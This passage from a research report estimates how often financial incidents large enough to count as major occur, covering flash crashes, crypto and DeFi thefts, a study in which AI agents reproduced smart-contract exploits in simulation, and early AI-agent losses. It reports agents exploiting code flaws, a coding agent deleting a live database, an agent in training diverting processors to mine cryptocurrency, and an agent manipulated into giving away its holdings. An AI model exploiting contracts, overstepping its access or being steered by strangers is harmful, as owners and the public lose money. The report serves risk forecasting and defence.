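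The joint report identified the fund's sale, in a market already short of buyers, as the trigger. The data company Nanex objected that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately at the best available bid. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen had the fund's own trading records and found that about half its orders were designed to do so. The fund also sold about half its contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising, and its individual sales did not closely coincide with the falls. Berman replied that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes.

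In 2015 American authorities added a second suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) described a program that kept four to six very large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. These orders made it look to other traders as though heavy selling was coming.

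Sarao admitted the spoofing. The court found that on 6 May his program changed its orders over 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of everything on offer. He agreed to pay more than $38 million, and a judge later gave him a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

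His admission concerned the imbalance in the order book, not the crash itself. He had also cancelled the program's orders by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, tested whether large orders that far from the current price usually move it. They found almost no effect and concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, although they could not rule out that some programs reacted to his orders. Their evidence supported the joint report's explanation. They compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another stressed day, when message traffic was even heavier and prices followed a similar path but did not plunge.

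Aldrich and colleagues also found that public reports of trades in a large index fund were up to 90 seconds late. They suggested that stale prices might have scared traders away, but called this idea preliminary. Berman's interviews are evidence against it, because most of the firms that supplied liquidity used direct feeds from the exchanges.

The role of high-frequency traders is clearer. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days, which suggests that they did not start it. They didn't cushion it either. In the stock market, 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded, and between 2:30 and 2:45 they were selling more aggressively than they were buying. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down, so the fund had to depend on buyers in Chicago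 alone.

The fund's order is the strongest candidate for a necessary cause of the crash, though a fragile market was probably necessary too. If an AI agent had been told to sell 75,000 contracts and had chosen the pace itself, the resulting losses would meet this report's causal test, because a slower sale would probably have avoided them.

### How a trillion dollars becomes a few hundred million

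UC Santa Cruz (2016), where Aldrich and Laughlin worked, put the temporary paper loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion. A market worth M that falls by a fraction d loses Md on paper, but if investors sell only a fraction f of it during the fall, at an average discount a, their actual loss is Mfa.

Suppose a $10 trillion market falls by 8%, a paper loss of $800 billion, and then recovers. If investors sell 0.1% of the market, or $10 billion, at an average of 3% below the recovery price, they lose $300 million, which is less than 0.04% of the paper loss. The fraction sold is small because the crash lasts only minutes and few buyers are left at the lowest prices. Almost 500,000 of Procter & Gamble's nearly 3 billion shares changed hands in the minute when the stock hit its low.

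No one has added up what investors lost on 6 May, but the losses of two groups can be roughly estimated. The first group had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops below a chosen level. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, estimated in her speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of such orders from individual investors. If those investors sold at 10% below the closing price, she said, they lost over $200 million.

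The 10% figure was an illustration, which Schapiro called conservative. An average discount of 5%, about the size of the fall in the whole market, would bring the total to $100 million. Cancelled trades would lower the total somewhat, but Schapiro told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonable prices and their trades were not cancelled.

The other identifiable loser was the fund. Menkveld and Yueshen concluded that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller. If the fund sold its $4.1 billion of contracts at an average price 2.5% below the level to which they later recovered, it lost about $100 million. Together, the two groups might have lost $300 million. This is a guess based on two assumed discounts, but the total probably exceeded $100 million, which would make the crash a major incident if an AI agent had caused it.

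### Circuit breakers and the test of August 2015

In 2010 the American stock market had market-wide circuit breakers, but they halted trading only if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 10%, and it did not fall that far. Regulators and exchanges have since lowered the threshold and added pauses for individual shares.

The market-wide circuit breakers now trigger when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The futures have their own limits, including a two-minute pause overnight if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

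For single shares, the SEC first approved a five-minute pause after any price move of 10% within five minutes. One freak trade could trigger the pause, so exchanges replaced it from 2013 with Limit Up-Limit Down, which bars trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the limit is normally 5% either way, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

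The system had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares. E-mini futures fell 5%, their overnight limit at the time, shortly before the New York market opened. The S&P 500 dropped about 5% within minutes of the opening, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. In December, SEC staff reported that Limit Up-Limit Down had paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three times each.

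Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on an exchange like company shares. A market maker values an ETF using the prices of the shares the fund holds, and trades those shares to limit its own risk. That morning some of the shares had not started trading and others were paused, so market makers quoted very low prices for the ETFs or none. The ETFs fell, were paused themselves and often reopened at a bad price. The system then set the next band around that price.

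One large ETF that tracked the S&P 500 fell by about 26% at its lowest point, while the index was down by about 5%. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at that low received about $7,400 for shares that had been worth $10,000 before the fall and should still have been worth about $9,500. The permitted price bands were meant to prevent absurd prices, but exchanges had little reason to cancel trades made within them, so some trades at very poor prices stood. Exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to extend a trading pause if the new price would be too extreme.

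The five-second pause in 2010 worked much better, probably because it stopped the whole E-mini market at once. Berman compared uncoordinated pauses to a stadium in which half the spectators stand and the other half sit. Announcing the threshold in advance can also cause problems. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The breaker closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it.

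The US market-wide circuit breaker halted stock trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The price falls that triggered it reflected news about the economy and did not reverse within minutes, so they were not flash crashes.

### Later flash crashes

Eight episodes between 2010 and 2025 were large enough to disturb an entire market. In each, prices moved by roughly 1% or more and recovered at least about half of that within hours.

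| Date | Market | Largest move | Duration of the worst part | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | US shares and index futures | Down 5–6% | Under 5 minutes for the index, longer for single shares | Large automated sale in a thin market |
| 23 April 2013 | US shares | Down about 1% | A few minutes | False news from a hacked account |
| 15 October 2014 | US government bonds | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points and back | 12 minutes | No single cause found |
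| 24 August 2015 | US shares and ETFs | Index down about 5%, some ETFs over 20% | Under an hour | Rush to sell at the opening, uneven pauses |
| 7 October 2016 | Sterling | Down about 9% against the dollar | Minutes | Several causes at a quiet hour |
| 3 January 2019 | Yen | Up about 4% against the dollar | Minutes | Forced selling of other currencies on a holiday |
| 2 May 2022 | Nordic shares | Stockholm index down about 8% | Minutes | Citigroup's mistaken order |
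| 10 October 2025 | Crypto | Bitcoin down about 14%, many tokens far more | About an hour | Tariff news, then forced sales |

In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story. Programs that scan news for alarming words probably did some of the selling, though people could have read the message and sold too. A fake press release had done similar damage to a single company, Emulex, in 2000. The 2013 hack is the clearest precedent for manipulation in the list, since the hackers needed no access to any trading system.

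The bond episode is harder to explain. On 15 October 2014, the prices of US Treasuries, government bonds that are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, shot up and fell back within 12 minutes, without any news that could account for it. Until then, the 2010 crash had seemed like an isolated event, according to the LSE's summary of the research by Kirilenko and colleagues. Five American agencies examined the trading records and reported in July 2015 that they could not find a single cause. They did find that firms had cut the size of their quotes shortly before the move, while the volume of trading rose to record levels.

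The Nordic crash had an obvious cause, the typing error that cost Citigroup $48 million. The bank's loss is probably only part of the total, because other investors also sold at low prices and Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades stand. In Knight Capital's case, by contrast, the firm that made the mistake bore nearly all of the loss.

### Markets without a common pause

Banks and electronic platforms trade currencies with one another around the clock, and no exchange can halt all the trading. The sterling crash began just after midnight in London, when New York had finished for the day and few traders in Asia had started. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the official inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including low trading activity at that hour, automatic stop-loss orders and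 sales of sterling by banks that had to limit their risk on options.

CME paused its sterling futures during the fall, but the rest of the currency market kept trading. Some firms relied on the futures price to set their own quotes, and the inquiry found that they appeared to have withdrawn from the market when that price was missing. The kind of pause that helped the E-mini recover may therefore have made sterling's fall worse. The yen's jump in 2019 came at a similar time of day, during a Japanese holiday and soon after Apple cut its sales forecast. An AI agent left to trade overnight would be active in these hours, when its owner might be asleep.

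Crypto also trades around the clock and offers ordinary customers far more leverage. When a trader's own money is nearly gone, the exchange's program sells the position at once, and that sale can trigger the forced sale of another trader's position. Stockbrokers can also force such sales, but they often give the customer time to add money first.

On Friday 10 October 2025, after the American stock market had closed, President Trump threatened a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges were still open, and over the next day they forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some exchanges ran short of buyers and closed profitable traders' positions to cover other traders' losses.

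The $19 billion is again much larger than the realised loss, because most of it was borrowed. If customers had put up a tenth of the value of their positions, they lost roughly $1.9 billion of their own money, and if they had put up a twentieth, about $950 million. The tariff news would have caused part of that loss even without forced sales, and Binance, the largest crypto exchange, paid customers about $283 million in compensation. After subtracting both, the loss almost certainly exceeded $100 million and may have exceeded $1 billion.

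### A rate for each market

The eight episodes over sixteen years give the rates below, with ranges calculated the same way as those for single firms. The count ends in December 2025 because episodes in 2026 may not yet be fully documented.

| Market | Episodes, 2010–2025 | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| Currencies | 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Government bonds | 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 to 0.30 |
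| Crypto | 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 to 0.30 |
| All four | 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.90 |

The figure for crypto is almost certainly too low. The market hardly existed in 2010, and the table leaves out earlier collapses such as that of 19 May 2021, when bitcoin fell by about 30% and regained much of the loss the same day. Counting that crash and starting in 2017 gives two crashes in nine years, or 0.22 a year, close to the rate for shares. The figure for shares is likely too high, because American stock markets receive more scrutiny than any others. It also covers a period when the safeguards changed twice.

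Of the eight episodes, only the crashes of 2010 and 2025 have evidence of a realised loss above $100 million, which gives a rate of 0.13 a year. The loss in August 2015 was probably also that large, given how far some ETFs fell, and including it would raise the rate to 0.19. Most of the eight probably cost investors more than $10 million. Only the October 2025 crash may have cost them more than $1 billion, which would give a rate of 0.06 a year. At the $100 million threshold, market-wide episodes have been somewhat more frequent than program faults at a single firm, which had a rate of 0.08 a year, but the ranges for the two rates overlap so much that the true order could be the reverse.

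These rates come from markets full of conventional trading programs. Whether AI agents would raise them depends on how similarly the agents behave, which researchers have so far studied mostly in simulated markets. The past cases are more useful for judging whether anyone could prove that agents were responsible. Investigators traced a crash to one firm's order in only two of the eight episodes, those of 2010 and 2022. In the bond and sterling cases, officials with privileged access to trading data found no single cause, so if agents set off a crash in either market, investigators might never trace it to them.

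The SEC needed until mid-August 2010 to assemble the share orders from one afternoon that May. Berman argued that a combined record of all orders would have saved months. But that record would not show whether an AI agent had decided to place an order.

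## Thefts from decentralised finance and the part AI plays in them

Every transfer on the blockchain is public, so analysts can usually estimate the loss from a decentralised finance theft within a day or two, without spending months assembling trading records. These thefts provide a base rate for the attack route, in which somebody uses an agent to steal. Large ones are far more common than runaway trading programs or flash crashes. The public record shows where the money went, but not whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent chose to take it.

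### Thefts by year

Most published figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, and DefiLlama, a data site. Chainalysis publishes yearly theft totals for all of crypto, and DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* is a running list of individual thefts. In the table below, DeFi includes bridges, which hold assets on one blockchain and issue matching tokens on another. The 2026 figures in the last row come from DefiLlama and most of the others come from Chainalysis, so that row is only roughly comparable with the rest.

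| Year | Thefts recorded | Stolen from all of crypto | Stolen from DeFi | DeFi thefts of at least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not established | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 0 |
| 2021 | Not established | $3.3 billion | About $2.3 billion | 3 |
| 2022 | 219 | $3.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 8 |
| 2023 | 282 | $1.8 billion | $1.1 billion | 2 |
| 2024 | 303 | $2.2 billion | Not established | 0 |
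| 2025 | Not established | $3.4 billion | About $0.8 billion | 2 |
| 2026, to 6 December | 383 | $8.9 billion | At least $0.8 billion | At least 2 |

The DeFi figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates. *DeFi Hacks & Exploits Statistics 2026* (Mohamed, 2026) cites data from the security firm Immunefi showing that DeFi losses fell by about 74% from their 2022 peak. Applying that fall to the 2022 figure of $3.1 billion gives $0.8 billion for 2025. The 2026 figure is the sum of the year's two largest known DeFi thefts and the $246 million rise in DefiLlama's running total for DeFi between late August and 6 December.

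DeFi used to be crypto thieves' main target. In the first quarter of 2022 it accounted for 97% of the $1.3 billion stolen, according to Fortune (2022). By late 2026 most of the stolen money came from exchanges that hold their customers' coins. DefiLlama's total for thefts across all of crypto rose by about $7.6 billion between late August and 6 December, and DeFi made up 3% of that increase.

The number of thefts is less reliable than the amounts, because the organisations keep adding cases later. Fortune reported that Chainalysis had counted 125 hacks in 2022 by mid-October, but Chainalysis's later figure for the whole year was 219. It also raised its count for 2023 from 231 to 282. The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count With ~70 Exploits* (2026) counted about 70 thefts, worth $746 million, in the second quarter of 2026 by mid-June. DefiLlama (2026) reported in its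 newsletter that the quarter's final count was 99, which was still a record.

DefiLlama's list now includes thefts as small as $2,260, so part of the rise since 2020 probably comes from better record-keeping. The list also has gaps. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa lost about $133 million of crypto in November 2026. Excluding one very large theft from the exchange Binance, DefiLlama's total rose by only $123 million between 29 October and 6 December, so it apparently did not include the bank's loss.

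### A few thefts account for most of the money

In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, and about $290 million from KelpDAO, which invests customers' ether. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) links both thefts to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation that works for North Korea. The two thefts made up over 80% of the value stolen in the second quarter, according to DefiLlama. The other 97 thefts that quarter averaged less than $1.5 million each.

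The two thefts' share of the year's total fell as larger thefts followed. They made up about 44% of the $1.3 billion that thieves had stolen by early September, but only 6.5% of the total up to 6 December, because thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October. The four largest thefts in DefiLlama's figures for 2026 are those from Binance, the exchange Bitget ($387 million), KelpDAO and Drift. They account for 83% of the money, and the other 379 thefts average about $4 million each.

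Losses were similarly concentrated the previous year. The three largest thefts made up 69% of losses in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Hacks, Theft Hit $3.4B in 2025, North Korea is Top Threat*, and the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit alone made up 44%. When losses are this concentrated, the yearly total depends mostly on whether a giant theft happened that year. A forecast of the first major incident should therefore be based on the number of large thefts rather than on trends in the total.

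Few groups can carry out thefts of that size. North Korean hackers took roughly 59% of the money stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis data reported in Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025). By early November 2026, their share for the year had reached 89%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026).

### Code flaws, stolen keys and deceived staff

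Thieves can exploit a flaw in a smart contract to make it release money its developers meant it to keep. They can also steal a private key, the secret number that authorises transfers from an address, or trick an employee into giving them access to one. An AI agent can search public code for flaws without contacting anyone. To get a key, thieves usually have to break into a particular company's computers or win somebody's trust over weeks, and AI has so far played a more limited part in that work.

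The table below sorts the 13 DeFi thefts since 2020 in which attackers took at least $100 million and the victims did not soon recover most of it. It excludes thefts from firms that hold their customers' keys and thefts of tokens that nobody could have sold for anything near their stated value.

| Main cause | Thefts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the code or voting rules | Cream Finance (2021), Wormhole, Beanstalk, Nomad and BNB Bridge (2022), Balancer (2025) | 6 |
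| Stolen or weak keys, a tampered website or deceived staff | BadgerDAO (2021), Ronin, Harmony and Wintermute (2022), Multichain (2023), Drift (2026) | 6 |
| Faulty checks on messages between blockchains | KelpDAO (2026) | 1 |

Thefts from Poly Network in 2021, Mango Markets in 2022, Euler in 2023 and Cetus in 2025 were initially as large, but the victims recovered most of the money. All four thefts exploited code or prices rather than stolen keys. People who find a flaw may be more willing to negotiate than a state that wants the money.

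Databases differ on whether compromised private keys or flawed code leads to greater losses. According to DefiLlama, private keys account for 44% of all the value stolen since 2016. Immunefi attributes 89% of DeFi losses in 2025 to flaws in the services' logic. Its data covers only DeFi services, so it excludes the giant theft from Bybit. That year's two largest DeFi thefts, from Cetus and Balancer, both exploited code.

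The security of private keys mattered more than contract code in 2026. Flaws in contract logic were the most common cause of theft in the second quarter, but they cost less on average than other failures. In November, 11 crypto wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million stolen, according to figures from the security firm CertiK reported in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026).

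The DeFi cases alone show the same pattern. Excluding exchanges, the November entries in DefiLlama's list add up to roughly $47 million lost through stolen keys and compromised computer systems and $14 million through flawed contracts. The largest theft through flawed code that month took $3.7 million from the lender Kava.

A flaw in code can also lead to stolen keys. In mid-November a thief took $10.4 million from a firm that traded on the exchange Lighter. A mistake in the firm's own signing software let the thief work out the firm's keys from public data. DefiLlama classifies this as a stolen key, but an agent that reads code well might find such a mistake.

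The large thefts give the rates below. The ranges use the same method as those for trading programs.

| Kind of theft | Events, 2020–2026 | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFi, at least $100 million | 13 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| DeFi through flawed code, at least $100 million | 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| DeFi, at least $1 billion | 0 | No estimate | Below 0.43 |
| Exchanges, at least $1 billion | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 |

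A rate of 1.9 thefts a year is about nine times the combined rate for single-firm program faults and flash crashes of that size. However, seven of the 13 thefts happened in 2022, and the other years average only one. The rate of thefts through flawed code has fallen even further, to about 0.25 a year, because Balancer is the only one since the start of 2023.

The record of 2026 thefts may be missing a large one. DefiLlama's total for thefts from bridges rose by $335 million between late August and late October. The increase could come from another theft above $100 million, or DefiLlama may have moved an older one, such as the theft from KelpDAO, into the bridge category.

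Smaller thefts are frequent. As of early December, DefiLlama had recorded at least one theft of $10 million or more, counting thefts from exchanges, in six of the previous ten full weeks. If thefts follow a Poisson process, the four weeks without one imply exp(−w) = 0.4, where w is the weekly rate. That gives w = 0.92, or about 48 thefts a year, though with only ten weeks of data the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 100 a year.

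### What agents can steal in a simulation

Smart contracts are convenient for testing whether agents can steal, because anyone can copy a contract and its money into a simulation. In a study for the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They gave agents the source code of each contract and a private copy of the blockchain as it had stood at the time. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. The researchers then ran the program on the copy and counted the attempt as a success if the agent ended up with at least 0.1 of a coin more than it started with.

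Ten AI models, given up to eight attempts at each contract, together reproduced 207 of the 405 thefts (51%). These simulated thefts were worth $550.1 million. Many of the original thefts are described in detail online, though, so the models could have learned the answers during training.

To deal with this, the researchers separately looked at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%. The success rate hardly changed, but the amount taken fell to $4.6 million, and two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of that. The agents' skill therefore seems genuine, but the $550.1 million mostly reflects how much a few old contracts once held.

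A year earlier, agents had exploited at most 2% of the flaws in these recent contracts and taken about $5,000. The researchers calculated that the takings had doubled every 1.3 months, and they expected that pace to slow. It must, because at that rate $4.6 million would grow within about 18 months to more than the $74 billion that DeFi held in mid-2026. The takings from a fixed set of contracts also cannot exceed what those contracts held, and the total jumps whenever an agent first exploits one that held a lot of money.

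The test was easier than real theft in some ways. The agents started with a million coins, worth billions of dollars in the case of ether, although a thief can sometimes borrow very large sums for the length of a single transaction. The simulation also had no rival thieves and nobody watching who could pause the contract. But the models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the success rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026.

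The researchers then tried contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts put on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept only tokens that had public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade against, which left 2,849. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, and each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One flaw was in a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards but paid them out instead.

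GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. A search like this pays if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the money it yields and c is the cost of the attempt. Here p was 2 in 2,849 and V averaged $1,847, so an attempt brought in about $1.30 on average and cost $1.22. Nobody would get rich on eight cents a contract, but the cost was already falling. Over four generations of Anthropic's models, the computing needed for a successful exploit dropped by about 70%.

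For large contracts, the cost of searching for flaws hardly matters. A thief who spent $10,000 examining a contract that held $50 million would break even with one success in 5,000 attempts. Such contracts are safe only if no thief's agent can find a flaw that the owners' auditors missed. The study did not test whether agents can find such flaws, since its 2,849 contracts were mostly small and obscure. Flaws that valuable do exist. Balancer lost over $120 million in November 2025 because of a rounding error in its code.

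The study also excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceived staff, because its agents could not attempt them. The benchmark therefore provides no direct evidence about thefts like those from Binance and Drift, which together account for about three quarters of the money stolen in 2026.

### Evidence that real thieves used AI

*AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, makes the boldest claim, that AI-powered tools enabled attackers to find and exploit weaknesses in DeFi, leading to losses of over $1.1 billion in a year. That is roughly equal to the whole sector's losses for the period, and more than half would be from Drift and KelpDAO, where flawed contract code was not the main problem. The entry is better evidence that security experts were worried than that AI caused $1.1 billion of theft.

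The theft from Truebit on 8 January 2026 is a more plausible candidate. A thief manipulated one of its smart contracts and took about $26.4 million in ether, according to ChainSec's *Documented Timeline of DeFi Exploits*. An agent might well have found the flaw, because Xiao and colleagues' agents exploited many similar ones. But a person could have found it by hand, and ChainSec's description is equally consistent with both. Even if an agent was responsible, the loss was about a quarter of the $100 million threshold.

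The evidence that North Korean hackers use AI in general is stronger than the evidence that they used it in any particular theft. In August 2026, researchers found that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, was running AI tools on its own machines to avoid monitoring and had built AI into much of its infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. After the Binance theft, other experts told Bloomberg that North Korean thieves were probably using AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. They were judging from how complex and precise the attacks had become, and *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed the use of AI.

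A theft's complexity is weak evidence that AI was involved, because these hackers were patient and skilled before they had AI. They robbed the Ronin bridge of about $620 million in 2022 after deceiving an engineer with a fake job offer. The Binance thieves used a fake job interview too.

According to Binance, the thieves used one of the exchange's own AI tools. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reported that the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered program. In September, a second engineer installed malicious software as part of a job interview with a company that did not exist. On 20 October, the thieves used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one of those systems and stolen credentials to start the withdrawals.

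Whether this theft counts as the first major incident depends on what the tool did. If the thieves gave it a goal and it carried out the takeover by itself, they had manipulated an agent that Binance had deployed. The theft might then already be the first major incident, since the loss was more than sixty times the threshold. If the tool only looked up information or ran commands that the thieves had typed, it was no more a cause of the theft than the laptop was. Binance's account does not show which of these happened. On present evidence the theft fails the causal test, because the thieves chose the target, the method and the moment, and they might have reached the two developers without the tool.

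Recoveries would not bring the loss below the threshold. By 3 November, Binance and other firms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). American authorities later seized over $1.2 billion (SecurityWeek, 2026, *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance*). Even if those amounts do not overlap, more than $2 billion was still missing.

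### AI assistance and autonomous theft

A thief can use AI heavily without an agent carrying out the theft. Suppose a thief asks a model to review 500 contracts, picks the most promising flaw from its report and sends the transaction. "AI-assisted" is a fair description because the theft might never have happened without the model, but a person chose to take the money and approved the step that took it. If the thief had instead given an agent a funded wallet, told it to make money and left it unsupervised, the agent would have chosen the victim, and the loss would count as caused by an autonomous agent.

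The distinction between AI-assisted and autonomous theft matters for a forecast because thieves will probably use AI as an assistant before they let it act alone. A thief who has found a flaw worth $100 million has good reason to spend a few minutes personally checking the program before running it, since a failed attempt can alert the victim. An unsupervised agent makes more sense for thousands of small thefts, each worth less than the time a person would spend supervising it. The first thefts by autonomous agents are therefore likely to be numerous and small, unless an agent happens to find a contract that holds a lot of money.

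Competition, however, could eventually make it worthwhile to leave even large thefts to an agent. If several thieves are scanning the same code, one whose agent waits for a person to wake up may lose the money to a rival. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found one of the two new flaws, a real thief independently exploited it and took about $1,000.

### Why the blockchain doesn't identify the thief

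A blockchain records the address that sent a transaction, the contract it called and the money that moved. The entry looks the same whether a person wrote the program, a model wrote it for a person or an agent did everything. Thieves can create as many addresses as they like without giving a name.

Automation doesn't prove that AI was involved. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. A simple script can do that. Conventional programs even take part in thefts on their own. In November 2026, somebody used an administrator's account to remove the protections on two pools of money at the lender RNT Lend. Two trading bots that scan the blockchain for easy profits detected this and took about $455,000, nearly as much as the $500,000 taken through the administrator's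 account.

Terminology also causes confusion. When the service HyprEarn reported unauthorised trading through its "agent wallets" that month, it meant accounts with permission to trade for a customer, whatever software operates them. In December a thief robbed Unlock Protocol by getting its members to approve a proposal disguised as an AI and automation project. A search of incident reports for "AI" or "agent" would find both cases, but neither is evidence that an AI agent stole anything.

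Proof would have to come from elsewhere, such as a seized computer, a confession or the records of the company that runs the model. Groups like Kimsuky that run models on their own machines leave no such records. Governments rarely publish the technical evidence behind their accusations, and North Korea denies the Binance theft. A major theft by an autonomous agent could therefore go unrecognised for years.

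Statistics might reveal AI's influence before any single case does. DefiLlama had recorded a little over 140 thefts in 2026 by the start of July, about 23 a month, and has recorded about 47 a month since. If AI caused that entire increase, half of the recent thefts would not have happened without it. That is an upper limit, because more complete records explain some of the increase and careless code written with AI may explain some more. Cheap scanning would produce an increase made up mostly of small thefts, but such an increase would not show how many of the thieves let an agent act alone.

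### The same tools in defenders' hands

Developers can run the same agents on their own contracts before anyone deposits money. The search costs developers no more than it costs thieves, and developers need to run it only once per version of the code. Xiao and colleagues released their benchmark partly for this purpose. For new contracts, defenders could well have the advantage, provided that developers run the search.

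The fall in DeFi losses between 2022 and 2025 suggests that defences had already improved before agents became good at this. In September 2025, automated monitoring at the lender Venus flagged suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack. ForkLog reported that the developers paused the service and quickly recovered the money, and that Venus's members later voted to freeze another $3 million under the thief's control, which left the thief with a loss. Chainalysis called this ability to detect and even reverse attacks "a fundamental shift", according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*.

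Simple limits on withdrawals work against both people and AI agents. In November 2026 a thief withdrew $2.2 million from the trading service Arcus, but a limit on the speed of withdrawals blocked another $3 million. DefiLlama's entry on the lender Sovryn describes a 24-hour delay that gave the lender's staff time to stop seven further withdrawals. Binance had no comparable limit. It detected the attack and suspended withdrawals, but the thieves were still moving money out nearly four hours into the attack.

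Defenders sometimes have to exploit a flaw before thieves do. When a flaw in a login service exposed the keys to many customers' wallets in November, the companies involved used the flaw to move about $5.6 million to safety.

Old contracts are the hardest to protect, because many cannot be changed and their developers may be anonymous or long gone. When an agent finds a flaw in one, its owner can either take the money or look for somebody to warn. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both contracts in which their agents had found new flaws. One developer never replied, and a volunteer rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the other developer, and the thief emptied that contract four days later.

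## Losses that AI agents have caused so far

As of early December 2026, the largest well-documented loss caused by an AI agent that its owner had deployed happened in February 2026, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. The highest estimate of the loss is about $450,000, but the holding was probably worth a tenth of that in cash. No confirmed case reaches $10 million, let alone $100 million. The Binance theft was large enough to pass both thresholds, but it would count only if the exchange's own AI tool turns out to have carried out part of the attack by itself.

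*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) examines nine real incidents to see whether an insurance scheme could have compensated the victims. It gives a sum for only two of them, Lobstar Wilde and a theft of DRB tokens in May 2026. Most of the others involved data or computing power. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, and in another, an agent in training diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. These incidents surely cost somebody money, but nobody has published a figure.

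### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026. He gave it $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to outside tools. It had a wallet, access to trading services and an account on X. Pash wrote that he had worked more on the agent's desires and autonomy than on guardrails, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

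Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. On 22 February a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him all the LOBSTAR it had, roughly 52.4 million tokens.

Pash later published an explanation. The agent had crashed because the name of one of its tools exceeded a character limit, and the crash kept it from saving its recent memory. After the restart it could still read its notes on disk, so it resumed buying tokens and giving them away, but it had lost any record of the 5% it already owned. It bought a small amount for the donation, checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase.

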